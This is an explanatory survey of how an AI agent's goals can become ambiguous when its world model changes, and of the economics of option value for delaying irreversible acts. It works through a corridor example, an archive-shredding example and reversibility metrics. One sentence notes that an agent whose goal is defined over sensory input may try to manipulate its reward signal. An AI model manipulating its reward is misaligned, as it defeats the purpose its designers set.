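# Keeping options open when the right interpretation of an agent's values is unknown

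## Values written in a world model that later changes

An agent that acts to achieve a goal needs a model of the world to choose its actions, and whoever writes the goal has to write it in that model's terms. When the model improves, a goal that looked exact in the old model can have several meanings in the new one. The agent must then act without knowing which meaning is right. One response is to keep options open by avoiding irreversible acts and putting off commitment until there is better evidence about what the goal meant.

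An agent's ontology, or world model, is the set of things, states and transitions it uses to describe its environment. Philosophers also use "ontology" for the study of what exists. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes that use from the one in computer science, where an ontology is the way a particular system represents reality. This section uses the computer science sense.

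A utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number to each state in an ontology's set of states $O_0$, with higher numbers for the states its designer prefers. The function is defined only on $O_0$, so if an agent replaces $O_0$ with a better set of states $O_1$, its utility function assigns no number to anything in the new model.

### When the terms of a goal disappear

This problem is called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe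 ontological crises in general as cases where the objects we value are missing from better models. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) approaches the problem from the designer's side. His agents carry a specification of the valued objects and look for structures in their learned model that match it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

A designer could avoid this problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

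Values can sometimes be carried over easily to a new world model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on a wiki about AI safety, supposes that people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article's default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y inherits X's place in the utility function, so a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. But suppose those people had also counted the "heat" of chili peppers as warmth. They would then learn that what they had considered one thing was two unrelated things, and the rule no longer clearly determines what inherits the value.

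The wiki article *Ontology identification* considers an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems precise, since diamond can be defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the AI can only consider universes built from indivisible atoms, evidence for nuclear physics will not correct its goal. It will favour a far-fetched hypothesis, such as that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics, and try to make diamonds outside the computer. If it can adopt a nuclear model, the common-sense fix is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. That definition includes carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon. Nobody could have asked in the old vocabulary whether carbon-14 should count. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know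 that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Redefining the term decides a question of value, even when all the physical or biological facts are known.

Each such way of reading the original goal in the new ontology is a value interpretation. An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. Here the claim is usually that a particular interpretation is right.

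Some concepts carry over safely from one world model to another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can guarantee that its hidden variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when two conditions hold. The observables must be independent of each other given the variable, and each observable alone must be enough to work out the variable's value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because it can be worked out from any chunk of the gas and, given the temperature, the detailed states of separate chunks are independent. Variables of this kind do not always exist. The result also covers only observables on which the two models agree, while an agent often adopts a new ontology because it predicts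 something different.

### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc's own method builds the translation from the structure of the two models. Each model has finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A matrix of transition probabilities $T^x$ for each action $x$ and one matrix of sensor probabilities $A$ describe the model completely.

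De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, so that the old utility function $U$ can be applied to new states. The new utility function is then $U \circ \phi$. The map is stochastic, so a new state may correspond to a distribution over old states, and its utility is the average over that distribution. He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how the states are labelled, and to be close to a one-to-one match when the two models are nearly the same.

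To find $\phi$ he also sets up a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. He chooses the pair so that either model can stand in for the other. Say the agent wants to predict what happens if it moves right. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its position into the old model, predict there, and translate the answer back. A good pair of maps makes the two routes agree for every action and in both directions, and makes the sensor predictions agree too. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is zero when the distribution $Q$ matches $P$ and grows as $Q$ becomes a worse approximation. The quantity to minimise is

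$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each, which would multiply matrices of mismatched sizes.)

His test case is a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and if it pushes against an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A hill-climbing program, which makes small changes and keeps those that reduce the total, started from random values and settled in several different places. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

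| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new cell divides among the old ones. New cell 5 corresponds wholly to old cell 4, so a goal worth 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere becomes one worth 1 in new cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. Most people would give this answer. De Blanc mentions another, that the agent should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected, but thinks it is barely plausible.

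The end cells have their own sensor readings, which anchor them, but the inner cells all look alike, so a goal about an inner cell translates less well. If the goal were "stand in the third cell", a variation de Blanc did not try, the utility would be 1 in old cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. The translated utility would then be the third row of the table, which is 0.496 in new cell 3 and 1 in new cell 4. Either new cell could be the intended one. In the four-cell corridor, the third cell from the left was also the cell next to the right end, and whoever set the goal had no reason to say which description mattered. With five cells, the descriptions fit different cells, since new cell 3 is third from the left and new cell 4 is next to the right end.

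The figure 0.496 measures how closely new cell 3 behaves like old cell 3 when the agent moves about, not the probability that the author meant new cell 3. The map in the other direction gives 0.283 for new cell 3 and 0.715 for new cell 4. The rule that labels are irrelevant also excludes facts that would settle which cell the author meant, such as whether the author was counting from the left. De Blanc suggests that a working agent would hold a probability distribution over many ontologies, with a translated utility function ready for each. But that distribution covers only which corridor the agent is in, so an agent certain that there are five cells could still not know which one to stand in.

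This kind of ambiguity can be harmless. De Blanc's agent cannot stand still in an inner cell, so the most it can do for either reading is occupy the favoured cell on every other step. Pacing between new cells 3 and 4 does that for both readings at once. The ambiguity becomes a problem when an act serves one reading and prevents the agent from serving the other. This would happen in the corridor if the agent had a single parcel to leave in the third cell and could not pick it up again.

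### The archive

The same conflict can arise in an archive, where an agent must free space while preserving "records". In the ontology its designers used, a record was a single thing, a document on a shelf. The agent's new model separates the paper original from the information on it, so "record" could mean either. Scanning the papers and then shredding them would preserve every record if the word means the information, but destroy them all if it means the originals.

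The UK government faced nearly this choice about the wills of England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice's *Storage and retention of original will documents* (2023) proposed keeping digital copies forever but the paper originals only for a limited time, except those of famous people. Storage cost about £4.5 million a year, and the ministry considered a digital copy just as good as paper for establishing what the dead person intended. It accepted that families and society might be emotionally attached to the originals, but expected this attachment to fade. The large majority of the almost 1,600 responses opposed any destruction. The Ministry of Justice's *Storage and retention of original will documents* (2025) reports that respondents pointed to forensic tests that only paper allows, and to blurred or missing pages in existing scans, which nobody could fix without the originals. The government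 decided not to destroy any of the 110 million documents, and accepted that they have historical value beyond their legal use.

That outcome does not make the originals reading correct for every archive. The US National Archives' *Intrinsic Value in Archival Material* (1982) lists nine qualities that can make an original worth keeping after an acceptable copy exists, and applies them to one series of records at a time. A file on prisoners of war who worked on American farms had none of the nine, so its custodians could copy it and request disposal of the original. The original photographs, films and recordings from the Air Force's UFO investigation had to be kept, partly because people would go on questioning their authenticity. The committee behind the paper warned that such judgements may differ between archivists and between generations.

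So an agent might reasonably be unsure. Let its credence be 0.7 that content is what counts and 0.3 that originals count, with these payoffs:

| | Content counts (0.7) | Originals count (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, then shred now | +10 | −20 |
| Leave the papers in place for the first period | −1 | −1 |

The figures assume that gains under one reading and losses under the other can be measured on the same scale. Weighted by credence, shredding now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. The loss from leaving the papers covers only the first period, and the value of whatever the agent does afterwards is added to it. If the agent had nothing more to learn, it would shred the papers and accept a 30% chance of an irreversible loss.

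### States, actions and rewards

Much of the formal work on such choices uses Markov decision processes, which Sutton and Barto describe in a textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in a state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. In the archive example, it has to include whether the papers still exist.

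One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. One example is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

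The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

A reward of 1 at every step forever then comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ looks only at the next reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted.

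A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. A state's value can differ from the immediate reward because it also includes later rewards, which depend on where the agent ends up. In a small grid that Sutton and Barto use, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving one square, but that square's value is only 8.8 for an agent that moves at random with $\gamma = 0.9$, because the exit leads to a spot where the agent is likely to hit the edge and be penalized. Leaving another square gives a reward of 5, but that square's value is 5.3 because its exit leads somewhere better.

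The textbook treats the reward as given from outside and as defining the task. An agent with two readings of "record" has one set of states and actions but two candidate reward functions. For each, it can compute a value function, which gives its attainable utility, the most it could still achieve from its present state if that reading were right. Shredding preserves attainable utility under the content reading but destroys it under the originals reading.

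### The hedging proposal

When an agent cannot tell which reading of its goal is right, *Ontology identification* recommends asking the programmers rather than optimising a probability-weighted mixture of the readings. This advice is strongest when different readings call for different strategies. But as the article points out, "programmer" is also a term in the old ontology, and the agent may no longer be sure what it corresponds to in its new model. Asking also takes time, and the answer is of little use if the papers are gone by the time it arrives.

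The hedging proposal covers that interval, and cases where there is nobody to ask. If an irreversible act is right under one reading and wrong under another, the agent postpones it. The agent keeps within reach the states that are valuable under any of the readings, looks for evidence about which reading is right, and commits later. The aim is to gain option value, the benefit of keeping a choice available.

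In the archive example, keeping options open means leaving the papers alone and accepting the loss of 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the agent can expect to learn in the meantime, and on whether any observation could bear on what "record" was supposed to mean. It also depends on whether the agent is right about what can be undone, which it judges with a world model that may itself need replacing. Paper decays even if nobody shreds it, so somebody has to choose the baseline course of events against which to measure a lost option. If there are thousands of conceivable readings instead of two, the agent cannot protect them all and needs a way to choose among them. It also needs a rule for when to stop keeping options open, since certainty may never come and others may not wait. The credence of 0.7 may be little better than a guess, in which case the agent needs a way of choosing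 that does not depend on it.

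## What waiting is worth when better information may come

Economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out how much this kind of hedging is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a tract now or later but can never restore it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related the idea to the value of information. They found that a planner who may learn more later will develop too readily if they compare only today's expected benefits and costs, because developing the land ends the chance to use what they learn.

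### The two-period model

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) sets out the argument with two periods and one irreversible yes-or-no act. In the first period, $x_1 = 1$ if the agent acts and $x_1 = 0$ if it waits. The second-period choice $x_2$ works the same way, except that an agent with $x_1 = 1$ must have $x_2 = 1$. The agent's payoff is $u_1(x_1)$ in the first period and $u_2(x_1, x_2, \theta)$ in the second, where $\theta$ is whatever the agent does not yet know. For a land planner, $\theta$ might be the future worth of the wilderness. For an agent with an ambiguous goal, $\theta$ is the right interpretation of its values.

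The value of acting now is

$$V(1) = u_1(1) + E\,u_2(1, 1, \theta),$$

where $E$ is the average over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by the agent's credences. Later learning cannot change this value because the agent has nothing left to decide.

The value of holding off depends on what the agent expects to be able to do in the second period. It may expect to learn $\theta$ and then choose ($V^l$), to choose without having learned anything ($V^p$, for postponing), or never to get another chance to act ($V^n$, for now or never):

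$$V^l(0) = u_1(0) + E \max_{x_2} u_2(0, x_2, \theta)$$

$$V^p(0) = u_1(0) + \max_{x_2} E\,u_2(0, x_2, \theta)$$

$$V^n(0) = u_1(0) + E\,u_2(0, 0, \theta)$$

$V^l(0)$ and $V^p(0)$ differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. With learning, the agent picks the best act for each $\theta$ before the average is taken, while without learning it has to pick one act for all of them. $V^l(0)$ is never below $V^p(0)$, because an agent that knows $\theta$ can always ignore it. Likewise, $V^p(0)$ is never below $V^n(0)$, because the agent does not have to use its second chance to act.

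Ordinary cost–benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting. The net present value is $NPV = V(1) - V^n(0)$, and the usual rule is to go ahead if it is positive. Traeger adds two corrections:

$$QOV = V^l(0) - V^p(0), \qquad SOV = V^p(0) - V^n(0).$$

The quasi-option value, QOV, is what learning adds, given that the agent has postponed the act. The simple option value, SOV, is what the agent gains from being able to act later even if it learns nothing. Together they make up the whole difference between $V^l(0)$ and $V^n(0)$, so acting now is better than waiting exactly when

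$$NPV > QOV + SOV.$$

A different measure came from finance. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated an investment project like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later without the obligation to do so. In Traeger's notation, their option value is

$$DPOV = \max\{V(1), V^l(0)\} - \max\{V(1), V^n(0)\}.$$

The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much better an agent can do when it may wait and learn than when it must act now or never. If the value is positive, the agent should wait. If it is zero, the agent should follow the usual rule of acting now if the net present value is positive and otherwise dropping the project. Fisher tried in 2000 to show that this measure and quasi-option value were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ.

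The economist A. M. Freeman had earlier shown a similar confusion when he concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that he had calculated the whole advantage of preserving over developing, which can be negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. Arrow and Fisher had said from the start that an irreversible act may still be the right one.

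Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. Having to pay this tax would lead a planner who ignores the prospect of learning to the right decision. But they agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis, not an input to it. An agent that has already calculated $V^l(0)$ counts the same benefit twice if it then adds a bonus for keeping its options open.

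### The archive with perfect learning

In the archive example, the agent's credence in the content reading was 0.7, shredding paid +10 or −20, and leaving the papers in place for the first period cost 1. Suppose also that papers kept after the first period bring no further cost or gain, that the agent counts later payoffs as fully as present ones, and that it learns for certain what "record" meant before the second period begins. The four values are then:

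| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shred now, $V(1)$ | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Wait, learn, then choose, $V^l(0)$ | −1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 6 |
| Wait, then choose without learning, $V^p(0)$ | −1 + the larger of 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Never shred, $V^n(0)$ | −1 + 0 | −1 |

The net present value of shredding is 1 − (−1) = 2, so under the usual rule the agent should shred. The quasi-option value is 6 − 0 = 6 and the simple option value is 0 − (−1) = 1. Their sum, 7, is greater than 2, so the agent should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 6 − 1 = 5, which leads to the same decision and is also the size of the gain from waiting.

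If content counts, an agent that waits shreds one period late and still gets its 10. If originals count, it avoids a loss of 20, and a 30% chance of avoiding that loss is worth 6. Subtracting the 1 that waiting costs leaves a gain of 5. The benefit of shredding cancels out because it is the same with or without the wait, so the gain depends on how bad the mistake would be, how likely it is, and what the delay costs.

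With these payoffs, waiting is better until the agent's credence in the content reading passes 0.95. At a credence of 0.97, shredding now is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 8.7. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.6, because an agent that did wait would benefit from learning the answer. The Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, and the agent should shred now.

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing evidence instead of before. Here it is also 5, because the best the agent can do without learning is to shred now for 1. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show that quasi-option value is the value of information conditional on the agent not having acted yet. It is never smaller than the unconditional value, and in the archive example it is larger by 1, which is what an agent with nothing to learn would lose by waiting.

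They also put dollar figures on a partly hypothetical case involving a perennial wild relative of corn found in a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would lead to a commercially useful crop, with benefits of at most $6.82 billion. They gave development of the land a 90% chance of paying off, with benefits of at most $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value was still $0.328 billion, because in some cases the crop would turn out to be worth more than the development. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. The probabilities are assumptions, so the figure illustrates the method and is weak evidence of what the plant is worth.

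### What the argument needs

In its discussion of cost–benefit analysis, the OECD says quasi-option value matters only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The case for waiting requires somewhat more than these three conditions, and small changes to the archive example show how much depends on each condition.

The case for waiting depends on the act closing off later options. Suppose the archive could completely undo a mistaken shredding for a total cost of 3, perhaps by buying duplicates from another collection. Shredding now would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, slightly more than the 6 from waiting, because an act that can be undone at low cost also keeps options open.

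The information has to arrive before the agent must act. If the building has to be empty before anyone can answer the question, waiting is worth 0 and the agent should shred now. If the answer comes in time with probability $q$, and otherwise the agent shreds in the second period without knowing, waiting is worth

$$-1 + 7q + 1(1 - q) = 6q.$$

Waiting is better than shredding now whenever $q$ is above one sixth. A modest chance of a clear answer is enough here because the possible mistake is much worse than the delay.

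Information is also worth waiting for only if it could change the agent's choice. If shredding gave +10 under one reading and +2 under the other, the agent would shred no matter what it learned, so finding out first would gain nothing. Even when the readings conflict, evidence that moves the agent's credence from 0.7 to 0.8 does not change what it would do in the second period. Evidence about what somebody meant is often this weak. The quasi-option value of 6 is an upper limit, reached only if the agent learns the answer for certain.

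Finally, the gain from waiting has to exceed the loss from delay. In the archive example, the agent should stop waiting if the loss from leaving the papers in place is more than 6. Delay may also make the payoff less valuable because it arrives later. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average. An agent that waits starts only if the project will pay 4, which gives it an even chance of a net gain of 3. If it values next period's payoffs at a fraction $\beta$ of present ones, waiting is worth $1.5\beta$, so it should wait only if $\beta$ is more than two thirds. None of these calculations accounts for what other people may do while the agent waits.

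### When the choice is a matter of degree

The archive agent either shreds the papers or keeps them, but many choices are about amounts, such as how much land to clear or how much money to save. If benefits rise in proportion to the amount, the best choice is still all or nothing, which is why Arrow and Fisher's result also holds for a planner who could develop only part of a tract. If each further unit is worth less than the one before, the result is no longer guaranteed.

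In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) use "irreversibility effect" for an agent's tendency to keep more flexibility when it expects better information. Let $\hat{x}$ be the first-period choice that leaves the agent most flexible. The effect holds if an agent that expects a more informative signal chooses a point at least as close to $\hat{x}$ as an agent that expects a less informative one does.

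A theorem Larry Epstein published in 1980 gives a test for which way the choice moves. Let $J$ be the best the agent can expect in the second period, given its choice of $x_1$ and the credences about $\theta$ it holds by then. The slope of $J$ in $x_1$ is how much a little more $x_1$ would be worth. If this slope is a concave function of the credences (one that bends downwards), the agent that expects better information chooses no more $x_1$ than the other agent, and if it is convex, no less. Better information makes the agent more likely to end up nearly certain one way or the other. When the slope is concave, its average over these more extreme credences is lower, so extra $x_1$ looks less valuable in advance.

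Epstein's example of saving shows how the irreversibility effect can fail. Someone divides a sum of money between spending now and saving. In the second period they spend part of the savings and invest the rest at an uncertain return, and in the third they spend the proceeds. Saving is the flexible choice, since they can spend savings later but cannot take back money already spent. Yet knowing that they will learn the return before investing does not always lead them to save more.

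Whether the prospect of learning makes people save more depends on how they value spending in different periods. Suppose the investment either quadruples the money or loses three quarters of it, with equal probability. Suppose also that first-period savings earn no interest and that all three periods count equally. For a person whose satisfaction from spending an amount $c$ is $\sqrt{c}$, the prospect of learning raises saving from 71.9% of the money to 73.8%. For a person whose satisfaction is $-1/c$, who suffers badly when spending is low and gains little when it is high, it lowers saving from 71.1% to 70.3%.

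The second person mainly wants to avoid lean periods. Knowing the return will help them divide their savings well between the second and third periods, so those periods look better provided for, and they can afford to spend a little more now. Economists say such a person has a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that spending in one period is a poor replacement for spending in another. This low elasticity, rather than risk aversion, seems to be why they save less. The usual formulas tie the two together, but when Narain and colleagues varied them separately in simulations, saving fell with learning only when the elasticity was low.

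*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005), a later version of their work, adds that the effect holds if information is worth more the more flexible the agent is. The archive example meets this condition. Information is worth 6 to an agent that has kept the papers and nothing to one that has shredded them, so the prospect of information can only favour keeping them. The condition fails for the person who fears lean periods. Information about the return is worth more when savings are small, because a bad investment then hurts more, so the prospect of information favours saving less.

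Economists disagree about how common such exceptions are. Narain and colleagues consider the savings case special because the benefits of an investment normally add up over time. Their reasoning would apply to an agent whose goal is a running total, such as the number of records preserved, but it might not apply to one that has to keep something at a steady level in every period.

Narain and colleagues also defend the effect in a case that Epstein had counted against it. A firm must buy its machinery before it knows what price its product will sell for, but it can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy either more machinery or less, depending on how easily labour can replace it. Narain and colleagues argue that both responses preserve flexibility, because the firm can respond to a wider range of prices with few machines if labour is a good substitute,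 but needs many if it is a poor one. Their argument works only because they measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. If flexibility means the range of actions still open, it does not depend on the machinery, since the firm can hire any number of workers either way. So we may need to decide what the options are for before we can tell which act keeps them open.

Other results are less favourable to waiting. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, found a necessary and sufficient condition, whereas Epstein's was only sufficient. They also found that the prospect of information has no fixed effect on today's choice in general. The models that give a definite answer are exceptions, although they include all the classical ones. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility when there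 is more uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects are also involved. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for yes-or-no acts like shredding than for decisions about how much to do.

### When caution is irreversible too

So far, only one of the agent's options has been irreversible. In environmental policy, the cautious option is often irreversible too. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) models when to adopt a policy that has such sunk costs and would prevent irreversible damage. Waiting keeps the money available but lets permanent damage accumulate, so there is an option value in waiting and another in acting now.

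The balance does not always favor caution. According to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, sunk costs and inflexible politics often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. Taking both into account can then lead to less conservation than considering the damage alone.

The archive could face the same problem. Suppose it can keep the papers only by signing a long lease that it can't cancel and that costs 8 in total. Waiting and learning would then be worth 7 − 8 = −1, and the agent should shred for an expected gain of 1. If it can rent storage for one period at a cost of 1, waiting is worth 6, as before. The two arrangements protect the papers equally well while the agent looks for an answer, but under the long lease it keeps paying even if it learns that the papers are worthless. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has to consider how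 easily it can stop being cautious. If every act forecloses something, the agent can't simply avoid irreversible acts and has to compare the losses.

### Learning by acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land, but sometimes only development provides it. For example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off a coast. Freeman analysed an extreme version in which any development, however small, reveals everything and nothing else reveals anything. Leaving the whole area untouched is then never best, because developing a tiny part would provide the information while preserving almost all of the land.

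Fisher and Hanemann accepted in 1985 that this kind of learning strengthens the case for some development, but they doubted it was typical, because the main uncertainty is usually about what the land would be worth if preserved. Research can often settle that without clearing any land. In the corn example, people found the plant by looking for it. Fisher and Hanemann also noted that merely considering a development can prompt people to do the research. The consultation on the wills of England and Wales worked this way, before anyone had shredded any wills.

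Acting can even help preservation when information comes from both waiting and acting. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) studies a planner who may learn the state of the world by waiting but is more likely to learn it after developing part of a resource. The testing value is the extra expected benefit of being able to learn through development.

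Take a forest that costs $x$ to preserve for the first period. It is then equally likely to be worth 1 or to be a burden of more than 1. The planner has a 50% chance of learning which it is without doing anything. Clearing trees adds to that chance in proportion to the share cleared, up to a third if the whole forest goes. Attanasi and Montesano's formulas give these results:

| Cost of preserving the forest for the first period | Share kept if information comes only from waiting | Share kept if clearing also gives information |
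|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 35% |

When preservation is cheap, a planner who can test clears a fifth of a forest it would otherwise have left alone. When preservation is expensive, waiting for information is not worthwhile on its own, and the planner would clear the whole forest if it could not test. The chance to test makes it worth keeping about a third of the forest in case the news is good.

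Testing is also worth more when the planner has a better chance of learning without it, because the trees left standing are then more likely to be useful. If information comes only from clearing, testing loses this added value. For the same overall chance of learning, the planner never preserves more than it would if information came only from waiting.

An archive could run a test of this kind by shredding one box and seeing whether anyone objects. The result would be useful only if the same question applied to the remaining boxes. If nobody objected to the loss of a box of farm-labour files, for instance, that would be weak evidence about a box of photographs. And if the aim is to find out what the designers meant by "record", asking them or reading what they wrote usually destroys less than shredding a box.

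### Information that comes too late

A test helps only if the agent still has something to decide afterwards. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, for agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Their planner scores each plan by the expected time to reach a goal, and counts an agent that gets permanently stuck as taking the whole episode. Plans can branch, so the agent's later actions depend on what it observes on the way.

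In one illustration, the direct route to a goal takes 10 steps but crosses ice that breaks half the time. Falling through uses up all 50 steps of the episode, so the direct route takes 30 steps on average and the agent should take a 20-step detour instead. A plan that branches on what the agent sees would not help, because the agent can't see beforehand whether the ice will break. In the other illustration, two doors lead to the goal and one of them is locked. Guessing takes 14 steps on average, while first checking a switch that shows which door is open takes 12, including 2 for the check. Here the branching plan is better, but only because the agent reads the switch before it chooses a door.

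According to the theorem, the branching plan does no better than the best fixed sequence of actions if, by the time the plan branches, the agent is either already stuck or has escaped to a state that is the same in every case. No branch can help a stuck agent, and the same continuation is always best for one that has escaped. The proof assumes that the agent predicts outcomes and travel times exactly.

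Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the planner in simulation. In four tasks where the irreversible failure came without warning, branching raised the success rate by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Most of the planner's improvement came from considering several possible futures and recognising which could still reach the goal. In the locked-door task, branching raised success from 59% to 71% with the learned model, and from 59% to 87% when the planner had the true simulator and the true time to the goal. But an agent that picks the wrong door can walk to the other one, so nothing in that task is irreversible. The task shows the benefit of looking first, but the evidence that this benefit extends to irreversible outcomes comes mainly from the proof and the small gains in the first four tasks.

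The same limit applies to an archive that scans its papers, shreds them and plans to change its policy if anyone complains. A complaint might save next year's papers, but not the ones already shredded. To protect all of them, the archive would have to announce its plan and give people enough time to object before it shredded anything.

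## How reversibility depends on the world model

The archive agent had a reason to wait only because nobody can put shredded paper back together. If it could have undone a mistaken shredding for a cost of 3, it should have shredded at once. But an agent relies on its world model to judge what it can undo, so when the model changes, an act that looked permanent may turn out to be easy to undo, or the reverse.

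### Getting back to the earlier state

An act is reversible to the extent that the agent can return to the state it was in before. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure this by how surely and how quickly the agent can get back. Write $N_\pi(x;y)$ for the steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ needs to travel from state $x$ to state $y$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount rate between 0 and 1. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is then

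$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

The reachability of a state $y$ is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, it is higher when the best route is faster and more certain. If an action leads from $s$ to $s'$, its reversibility is $R(s';s)$, the reachability of $s$ from $s'$.

When $\gamma_r = 1$, speed no longer matters and the formula reduces to the agent's best chance of ever getting back:

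$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi P(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty).$$

Suppose the archive scans a file, shreds the paper and later wants a complete paper copy. Printing takes one step, but the scan has a 2% chance of missing a page, which nobody could then replace. The undiscounted reversibility of shredding is 0.98. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, it is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97.

The discount rate also determines how long a recovery can take before the change is treated as practically irreversible. If each step is a year and a change takes a thousand years to reverse, its reversibility is about 0.00004 with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ but 0.37 with $\gamma_r = 0.999$. Climate scientists also have to choose a time scale. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.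 In the panel's fifth assessment, a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the change itself had taken. The sixth assessment compares recovery with "the time scale of interest", so applying its definition requires deciding whose interest counts.

One state can be easy to reach from another even when the return is hard. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article about strategy for social movements, gives the example of a white cloth, which is easy to dye black but hard to make white again. A world model that measures distance symmetrically can't represent this difference. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a planner using such a model increases the penalty for getting stuck by at most three times the length of its plan, however long the episode is, so it may choose a risky short route over a safe long one.

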